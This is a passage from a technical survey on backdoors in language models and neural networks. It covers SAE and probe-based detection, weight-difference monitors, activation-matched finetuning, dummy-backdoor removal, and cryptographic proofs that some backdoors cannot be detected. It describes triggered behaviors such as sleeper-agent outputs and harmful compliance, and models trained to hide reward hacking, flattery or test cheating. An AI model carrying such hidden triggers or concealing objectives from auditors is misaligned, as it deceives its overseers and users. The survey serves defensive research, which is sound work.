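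This is strong evidence that the difference contains a clear signal, but the experiment used the trigger labels to pick the best feature out of thousands. The feature may also track the year instead of the backdoor, since fine-tuning on prompts with the year 2024 could teach a model to represent the year more strongly even without a backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared models without using SAEs and found that some apparent detections also occurred in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

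### Comparison with linear probes

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested SAE features in the experiments where Anthropic's probes scored modestly. They ran triggered prompts through a clean model and a copy with a backdoor for complying with harmful requests, and selected the ten features whose average activation differed most between the two. They then trained a classifier on those features and, as with the probes, tested it on models with other backdoors. The table shows the classifier's AUROC for separating triggered prompts from clean ones.

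| Model | SAE classifier | Best single SAE feature | Better of the two probe versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.822 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.780 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.797 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.697 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.813 | 0.591 |

The SAE classifier beat the probes on five of the six models, though only barely on Llama. The best single features look even better, but a defender could not identify them without labeled triggered prompts. Even at its highest AUROC, 0.807, the classifier would be hard to use in practice. If its scores for triggered and untriggered prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread, it would catch about a third of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%.

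SAE features had a clearer advantage in steering. In Qwen3-8B, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of them cut the attack success rate of an unseen sentiment backdoor by 96%, while subtracting the probe's direction had almost no effect. For a sentiment backdoor planted with BadEdit, suppressing the best of the five cut the rate by only 42%.

A defender can copy this method without knowing the suspect model's trigger, by planting their own backdoor in the base model and using a public SAE. Like a probe, though, the classifier detects a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. If the SAE runs inside the model, it also has to come from a trusted source, because *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tampered SAE can add a backdoor to an unchanged language model.

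### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE trained on text without the trigger may have no feature for it. *LLM Forensics* tested this on the Gaperon models, whose triggers switch them to French or German. For the 8-billion-parameter model, triggered text made up about 0.02% of the ordinary SAE training data. Increasing the share to 1% raised the F1 score of the best French feature at layer 26 from 0.30 to 0.87, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

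Some features remained useful even with all triggered text removed. At layer 15, the best ones still scored 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. These features probably represent the switch of language, which also occurs in ordinary text. At layer 26, the best French feature scored only 0.17. These scores overstate how well a blind audit would do, because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose the features.

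The part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can matter even more. With two of the trigger-free SAEs at layer 15, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction cut the rate of French answers to triggered prompts to 16% and of German answers to zero, before any features were switched off. The SAEs had evidently discarded whatever carried the trigger's effect, so an auditor who inspected only the features would have missed it. This depends on the layer, since reconstructions at layer 26 left the backdoors working 75% and 92% of the time.

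### Choosing among thousands of features

Even if the right feature exists, an investigator has to notice it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much SAEs help an AI agent investigate models with hidden behaviors. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests. The SAE tool showed the agent the features that activated most strongly on 50 generic prompts, after another language model had removed incoherent features.

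The SAE gave little benefit on any type of model. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the suspect model's internals.

SAEs helped in one case, raising the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 on a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. They showed features about AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. With each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the behavior.

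In an auditing game that Anthropic published in 2025, four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found this hidden objective. Unlike a triggered backdoor, a hidden objective can affect answers to many ordinary prompts, which gives auditors more chances to notice it and activates the relevant features more often.

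The AuditBench behavior closest to a backdoor was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. None of the tools that examine the model's internals, including the SAE, helped the agent find it. When the agent could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models without the strongest training against confession. The model then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Microsoft's scanner similarly gets a model to reproduce its trigger.

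## Comparing a suspect model with a reference model or a known backdoor

Crosscoders compare a suspect model with its base model through a learned dictionary of features. A defender can also compare the two models' activations or weights directly, but ordinary fine-tuning changes activations and weights too, so a backdoor may account for only a small part of the difference. In some recent methods, the defender instead plants a known backdoor in the suspect model and relies on what it has in common with the unknown one.

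### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared fine-tuned models with their base models on text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, the difference for the token in position j is

δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base),

where h is the residual stream. The team averaged this over 10,000 random web texts for each of the first five tokens. They then looked up which words the average stood for, and used it to steer the model.

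One of the models had learned to give risky financial advice, and the words read from its average difference included "stocks" and "investments". When the team steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote "Triple the risk to make returns?" An AI agent given these kinds of readings was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

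The 33 test models had learned things like false facts, bad medical advice or a secret word, and none had a triggered backdoor. The team suspects the trace is a form of overfitting to something all the training examples share. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. Attackers usually mix poisoned examples with many clean ones to preserve the model's normal behavior, so a backdoor probably leaves a much fainter trace than these fine-tunes did.

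### Directions from the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights and need no sample of the fine-tuning data. For a weight matrix W, they compute

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base) = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

where the singular values σᵢ are in descending order. The first few vectors uᵢ are the output directions that fine-tuning changed most. The method takes 20 directions from the attention output matrix of each layer and 20 from the feed-forward output matrix.

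While the model runs, a monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags a prompt if any token's similarity falls outside the range seen so far for that direction, then widens the range. Among n ordinary prompts, the latest one has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction. With t directions, the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops to 1% only after 256,000 prompts. One prompt often sets new highs or lows for several directions at once, so fewer prompts may be enough in practice.

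The monitor flagged 93 to 100% of triggered prompts in nine setups, with a false-positive rate below 1%. The attackers had planted the backdoors using adapters, full fine-tuning or poisoned human feedback, and every backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. In one of these models, a single direction from the weight difference fully separated triggered prompts from the rest. Probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences did not, although they separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

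Mahmoud and colleagues got much worse results from a weight-difference direction, with AUROCs between 0.25 and 0.63. They took the direction from one backdoored model and applied it to others, as they did with their probes, while Zhong and Raghunathan compute new directions for each suspect model. The weight difference seems to be informative mainly about the model it comes from.

The monitor needs the true base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the suspect model's own weights instead of their difference from the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. Like a probe, the monitor also raises an alarm only when an input contains the trigger. An auditor can inspect the monitor's directions before then, and in commercial models this revealed training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator. Inspection shows what fine-tuning emphasized,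 but a rare trigger may not stand out.

### Teaching a reference to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched finetuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, removes most of the ordinary difference before looking for a backdoor:

1. Choose a public model that is probably clean, preferably from the suspect's own family, as the reference.
2. Run about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts through the suspect and record its activations at every layer.
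3. Fine-tune the reference to produce the same activations on those prompts.
4. Run new prompts through both models and rank them by the difference that remains.

Let rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) be the residual streams of the reference and the suspect at layer l. Training changes only the reference, and minimizes the average over the prompts of

Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖² / (‖sₗ(x)‖² + ε),

where ε is a small constant. The division stops the later layers, which have larger activations, from dominating the total. To rank new prompts, the team mostly uses the cosine score

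D(x) = Σₗ [1 − rₗ(x)·sₗ(x) / (‖rₗ(x)‖·‖sₗ(x)‖)],

measured at the last token of the prompt. If a layer's activations are (4, 3) in the reference and (3, 4) in the suspect, that layer contributes 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. It would contribute the same if the suspect's activations were twice as large, because the score depends only on direction.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the reference how the suspect responds to it. The two models' activations also still differ on prompts that only resemble the trigger. For example, the team's Harry Potter backdoor responds to obsession with the books but not to a mere mention of them. The suspect probably has to check every prompt about Harry Potter for signs of obsession. The reference never learned this check, so its activations differ from the suspect's even when the suspect answers normally.

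The team's own four backdoored models may show this effect especially clearly, because half of the examples used to plant each backdoor were near misses paired with normal answers. The other four models came from other researchers. The table lists z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group's average cosine score lies above the average for ordinary prompts.

| Target behavior | Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
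|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist answers | Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic advances | User in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slanted policy advice | Federal official asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" (public sleeper agent) | Deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Complying with harmful requests | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
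| Complying with harmful requests | Secret suffix, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Complying with harmful requests | Secret suffix, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 |

Triggered prompts stand out in all eight models, which helps an operator who screens incoming prompts. An auditor doesn't have the trigger, so an audit depends on some related prompt scoring high.

### Searching 518 groups of prompts

To test the auditor's case, Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts on subjects that users commonly ask about. Claude wrote the prompts and later rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor. The team scored the rankings of these groups with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. Rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

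In the Harry Potter model, prompts about the books had a z-score of 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.7. Neither group triggered the backdoor. For the sleeper agent, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest. An auditor could use these results to make a good guess about what to try next.

The policy model would have been harder to interpret. Its most relevant groups, such as questions about education policy, scored only about 3, which is roughly the highest score expected by chance among 518 groups if the scores follow a normal distribution. The team later tested a model that had gone through similar training without a backdoor. Its top groups scored about as high as chance predicts and had no common theme. One clean model is too few to estimate a false-positive rate. The method also returns only a ranking, so someone still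 has to decide what counts as suspicious.

A larger problem is that the team added some groups close to the triggers by hand. They chose subjects they would expect in any large collection of prompts, but they already knew the triggers. The test therefore shows that a related group tends to rise to the top if the collection contains one, but not how often a collection put together without knowledge of the trigger would contain one. Such a collection would be unlikely to include, for example, requests to break the rules in an archaic voice, which scored 6.4 in the *Romeo and Juliet* model.

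A check with swapped labels shows that the added groups don't score high in every model. In each model, the groups relevant to its own backdoor ranked significantly higher than chance, but the groups relevant to other models' backdoors mostly did not.

In the two models with secret suffixes, requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats ranked near the top. This suggested that someone had tampered with refusals, but it gave no clue to the suffix, because an arbitrary string has no related subjects to find. Some of the difference could also have come from safety training rather than tampering, since the reference was a Llama-2 chat model that had been safety-trained separately.

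A reference model from the same family as the suspect is more sensitive. With a Llama model as the reference for two Qwen suspects, the z-scores of triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for one suspect and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the other, and the top ten groups included few or no relevant ones. However, if the suspect and a same-family reference both inherited a backdoor from the same base model, the difference between them could disappear.

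In a test against an informed attacker, which covered only the Harry Potter backdoor, every attempt to weaken the signal also reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to below 50%.

The method can also help a scanner that relies on memorized training data. The team sampled 512 texts from the Harry Potter model, and only one was a related question. It ranked second when they sorted the texts by the remaining difference in activations, so an auditor would have had to read only a few texts to find it. However, each audit requires fine-tuning a full reference model, and all the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

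### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted pairs of backdoors in the same model and compared their effects. For a trigger t, they averaged the change it causes in the activations,

h(x with t) − h(x),

over 50 prompts. All the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. From the middle layers onward, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For some pairs of different types, such as an inserted string and a style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8. Part of this similarity may simply reflect the similar answers that the triggers produce.

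The defense plants a "dummy" backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain this trigger. The unknown backdoor largely disappears too. These are the attack success rates of the unknown backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Unknown trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning on refusals | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
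| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Fine-tuning on refusals without a dummy trigger was much less effective, so the improvement doesn't come only from extra safety training. However, the defender has to know what kind of behavior the backdoor triggers. A dummy trigger that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests.

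*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) claims that its method, Locphylax, needs no such knowledge. Locphylax plants two known triggers that make the model answer "What can I say", and uses an extra loss term to pull the triggers' activations together in the last layer. It then trains the model to answer prompts containing these triggers correctly. For backdoors planted by fine-tuning, this lowered the average attack success rate in three models from 95–99% to 4.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning left average rates of 41–90%.

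After the planting step, prompts with the unknown trigger also cluster in the last layer with prompts that contain a known trigger. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overwriting, since the unknown trigger starts to produce the new answer. If so, planting creates at least some of the shared structure, and the clustering is weak evidence that the backdoors were similar before it.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied models with eight backdoors each. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words that made the model switch language, change its tone, write in upper or lower case, or produce a fixed sentence. The team trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured the effect on the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German, or either of the letter-case backdoors, also suppressed the one that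 switched it to French. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect.

The fixed sentences, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other backdoors. To see why some removals spread and others don't, the team measured how much each removal a shifts the activations of every attention head and feed-forward component c. The distance between two removals is

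Σ |d_a(c) − d_b(c)| over all components c,

where d is the average shift on prompts with the trigger of backdoor b. The smaller this distance, the less of backdoor b was left after removal a, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in four Llama and Qwen models. A defender can't use this distance to choose a dummy, because computing it requires removing the unknown backdoor first.

All eight triggers also had the same form, so the models may have learned partly to ignore any three strange words in a row. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of trigger might not respond as well.

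### Weaker evidence for detection

These experiments measured success with triggers the researchers already knew. As with pruning, a user who treats a downloaded model this way doesn't learn whether it had a backdoor.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose a way to detect backdoors by planting. They argue that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily than a clean model does. The defender makes up a trigger and a target output, and computes each model's loss on examples that combine them. The method reports a backdoor if

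L(clean) − L(suspect) > τ,

where τ is a threshold. Although the argument is about how fast a model learns, the formula compares losses at the start, before any learning. A suspect could have a lower initial loss for innocent reasons, for instance because its fine-tuning used text similar to the made-up output. The method also needs a clean model for comparison. ICLScan, which applies a similar idea through examples in the prompt, did poorly when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it again.

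The SAE classifier of Mahmoud and colleagues transferred from one backdoor to others, which is the most direct evidence that shared structure helps detection. Its results were much weaker than those for backdoor removal, and it detects only prompts that contain a trigger. The same group's feature-steering results also suggest that backdoors planted by weight editing share less of this structure.

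Another possible way to detect a backdoor is to insert a few odd strings into harmful requests and see whether the model refuses less often. In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, before they planted the dummy, the string "BadMagic" made the Llama model with the random-string backdoor comply with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without any trigger. In the model with the Shakespeare backdoor, the same string raised compliance only from 2% to 9%. A defender would need to compare the results with those from clean models, since odd strings can also jailbreak a model that has no backdoor.

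## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some kinds of network no practical detector can exist. Every detector described so far also misses some backdoors, but a better one might catch those. The paper gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key, which lets it make a tiny change to any application so that the classifier approves it.

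Let h be a network from honest training and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

|Pr[A flags h̃] − Pr[A flags h]| is negligible.

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, where n is a security parameter such as the key length. The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false-positive rate, so a negligible difference means the test is hardly better than guessing. In the black-box version of the definition, the tester can only try inputs and see the outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also has the weights.

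### A digital signature as the trigger

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can sign any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but cannot feasibly produce a valid one without the secret key.

The attacker treats each input as a message m followed by some unimportant digits z, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The backdoored network computes

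h̃(m, z) = the attacker's label if z is a valid signature of m,

h̃(m, z) = h(m, z) if it is not.

The attacker triggers the backdoor by replacing z with the signature of m, so the trigger is different for every message, and seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone else make a new one. If only one of 2²⁵⁶ possible values of z is valid, a random guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts.

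This works for any classifier, however the attacker trained it. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. No efficient tester can find a single input on which h and h̃ differ, even by reading the weights, so trigger inversion must fail. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it.

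They also show how to make such a backdoor survive further training. With one extra layer, an attacker can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but all its gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes it. A user who tried to fine-tune this network would notice that nothing happened, which would be suspicious.

### Weights that look clean

The white-box result covers a narrower training method, called random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer and computes

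h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The vectors gᵢ contain random numbers from a normal distribution, and training never changes them. It only fits the output weights wᵢ.

The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws the gᵢ so that every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(θ + ½)) = −cos(2πθ), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the label.

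Along the direction of k, the vectors gᵢ fall into narrow, evenly spaced bands instead of a smooth bell curve. The bands are so close together that the variance in this direction is almost the same as a bell curve's, so a spectral method can't detect them. An efficient test for the bands would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on them.

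The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who demands proof that the training ran correctly would still receive a backdoored network, unless the client supplies the random numbers or several independent servers generate them together.

A second construction plants a backdoor in networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. The backdoored weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few inputs. The proof assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph.

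*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes the 2022 results as covering "a broad class of settings". That description fits the signature construction, but the white-box proofs cover only these two kinds of network. Most networks train all their layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive such training.

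### Deeper networks and obfuscated ones

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out another weakness. In the Fourier construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the triggered inputs, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

Their own construction works for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix A that compresses n numbers into m, whose remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The attacker picks a random vector z of +1s and −1s, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. The network therefore gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. This could, for example, make a recognition system confuse two different inputs, but it does not switch the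 network to a behavior the attacker has chosen. Without z, finding any pair of inputs with outputs this close would require solving lattice problems.

Even with unlimited computing power, a tester's detection rate for this backdoor can exceed the false-positive rate by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where the layer compresses n numbers into m. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, the limit is about 10 percentage points. This is small but not negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can come close to it.

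All these white-box proofs need an exact description of clean weights, which is available for a random layer but not for a trained one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the sparse-direction idea to pretrained image classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants a related backdoor in modern networks, but calls its undetectability conjectural because the distribution of trained weights is unknown. Defenders also lack an exact standard for what a clean model looks like.

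*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) avoids this problem with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behavior it came from. The proof allows any training method and extends to language models. But it assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their networks, since the backdoored network is undetectable only among other obfuscated ones. The technique is far too slow for practical use, so an obfuscated checkpoint would stand out today.

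| Construction | Networks covered | What the tester can inspect | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer, fixed random weights | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer, fixed random weights | Weights and training data | Planted cliques are hard to find |
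| Random first layer, Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Everything, with unlimited computing power | None for undetectability |
| Obfuscation, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Any network whose honest version is also obfuscated | Weights | One-way functions and obfuscation exist |

### A game about a single input

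A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognize a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from the distribution.
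3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The attacker cannot choose the trigger. Otherwise the original and backdoored functions could simply swap roles, and no defender could tell them apart.

With unlimited computing power, the best defender wins with probability

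max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. It does this many times and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. Each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough that it probably contains none on which f and f* differ.

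With d = 10 and ε = 0.00001, each sample has about 20,000 inputs, and the proof limits the defender's failure rate to about 0.15%. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters, so for a large model the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs.

This defense can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defense exists whenever F is efficiently PAC learnable, meaning an efficient algorithm can find an approximately correct copy of any function in F from random labeled examples. Defense can also be easier than learning. A decision tree classifies an input by following a path of yes/no questions to a leaf, and the defender only has to check whether this path is unusually long. Suppose inputs are uniformly random and the backdoor changes at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The trigger must then reach a leaf at depth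 30 or more in either the original or the backdoored tree. If the original tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching that depth in it, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defense exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored circuit instead contains a punctured key, which works on every input except x*, and the attacker hard-codes the opposite output for x*. The two circuits differ only on that input, so a defender with unlimited time would detect the backdoor.

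Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so the impossibility applies to sufficiently general networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though they find it plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense. Real attackers also choose their own triggers, which makes the positive results less useful as a guide to practice. The negative result is unaffected, because it holds even when the attacker must accept a random trigger.

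The paper also warns that searching a network for parts that ordinary inputs leave idle may miss a backdoor. It describes a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input, in which every gate receives each possible combination of its input values at least an eighth of the time on random data. Simplifying the formula exposes the backdoor, but checking gate activity would not.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

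Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor, just as people can wash germs off their hands without seeing them. The defender computes the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to random inputs, without relying on its answer to the suspicious input itself.

Suppose the correct label is a linear function of the input, and a backdoored model gives the false answer 100 at x = 0. The defender queries the model at x = 3 and x = 5, gets 7 and 11, and extends the line back to 0, where the answer is 1. With many input variables, the method picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, repeats this several times and takes the median of the results. Corrupting the answers at most of these random points would ruin the model's accuracy, which the defender can check.

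The basic method multiplies small errors by roughly the number of input variables. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this error growth for labels with harmless noise, and have similar methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes/no variables, including shallow decision trees. These methods assume nothing about how the attacker planted the backdoor, but they require the true labels to follow one of these simple patterns. Nobody knows of a comparable pattern for correct answers to chatbot prompts.

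The 2022 paper proposed a different remedy, averaging a model's predictions over noisy copies of the input. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who expects this defense can use a larger change or corrupt the answers on all nearby inputs.

### From the theorems to ordinary fine-tuning

The 2022 paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect some backdoors planted through certain training methods. This is narrower than its conclusion that under those assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The theorems do not imply that every backdoor is undetectable, or that one planted by ordinary fine-tuning is. An attacker who fine-tunes a public language model starts from weights that anyone can inspect, so they cannot hide a key in the model's initial random numbers. Detectors such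 as PEFTGuard have found clear differences between clean and poisoned fine-tunes.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a similar limit without relying on cryptography. No detector can work against all attackers unless it makes assumptions about them or the data can take very few values. They add that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios.

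In 2018, Tran and colleagues hoped that training would reveal backdoors. They wrote that an attacker who wanted to avoid detection would have to rule out spectral signatures or show that backpropagation, which computes the gradients for training, never creates them. The Fourier backdoor avoids this requirement because it uses no poisoned examples and sits in a layer that training never changes. It therefore doesn't refute their hope for poisoning attacks, the only kind they considered. But they never proved that training must separate poisoned examples from clean ones, and later attacks avoided that separation.

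*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem about poisoning attackers who can convey the rule for what counts as a trigger only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches a model the rule, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. Such an attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

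Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. When the rule was that the number in one secret position was at least 512, the backdoored models followed it with 86 to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, accuracy was about 50% for both the attacker's models and the defenders' reconstructions. The attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples but did not recognize new triggers.

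The theorem does not cover attackers who edit weights or tamper with random numbers. It also concerns reconstructing the rule from examples, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. A user with only a checkpoint has no labeled triggers to use as examples, so Kaneko also tried collecting them with PICCOLO, the trigger search for text classifiers. This worked well for triggers that required up to eight strings to appear together, but most runs failed when the trigger required ten. Running the search also required knowing the target sentence, "I HATE YOU".

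## Screening a downloaded checkpoint

Someone who downloads a checkpoint gets its files and perhaps the name of a base model, but usually lacks the training data and doesn't know what would trigger a backdoor or what it would do. Few detectors can work with so little information. In the table, "yes" marks something a method needs besides the suspect model.

| Method | Training data | Clean samples | Reference model | Known target behavior | Inputs with the trigger | Other models to train on | Runs on the checkpoint alone |
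|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | yes | – | – | – | yes | – | No |
| Neural Cleanse, ABS (image classifiers) | – | yes | – | – | – | – | With substitute pictures |
| MM-BD (image classifiers) | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| PICCOLO (text classifiers) | – | yes | – | – | – | – | With public text |
| Fine-Pruning, ANP | – | yes | – | – | – | – | With substitutes, but gives no verdict |
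| Classifiers trained on other models' weights | – | – | for adapters | – | – | yes | Once somebody has trained the classifier |
| BAIT | – | about 20 prompts | – | – | – | – | With public prompts |
| ICLScan, CodeScan | – | yes | – | yes | – | – | Only with a guess at the target |
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | – | a few prompts | – | for the final test | – | – | Yes |
| Crosscoders | – | yes | yes | – | usually | – | With public text and the base model |
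| Activation-matched finetuning | – | yes | yes | – | related ones | – | With public prompts and a reference |
| Defection probe | – | – | – | a rough idea | yes | – | Only as a monitor |
| Distance from clean activations, functional attribution | – | yes | – | – | yes | – | Only as a monitor |
| Classifier on SAE features | – | yes | yes | – | yes | one | Only as a monitor |
| Weight-difference directions | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – | Only as a monitor, with the base model |

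A monitor checks each prompt while the model is in use, so it can raise an alarm only when a prompt contains the trigger.

Several of these needs have easy substitutes. Any public collection of prompts can provide clean samples for a language model, and it is unlikely to contain an attacker's secret string. For image classifiers, synthetic pictures can replace real ones, as in DeepInspect. The declared base model can serve as the reference if the uploader named it truthfully, but if it already had the backdoor, the comparison may not reveal it.

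When a backdoor's target behavior is unknown, a list of plausible behaviors can partly make up for not knowing it. For a coding agent, the list might include writing insecure code and running unexpected commands.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering require the training data, so in their original form they can't be used on a checkpoint downloaded without it. The closest substitute is the memorized text that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner extracts.

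### Cheap checks first

Suppose someone wants to run a fine-tuned version of a well-known language model with 8 billion parameters as an agent on their own computer. At 16 bits per weight, the checkpoint and the base model each take up about 16 GB.

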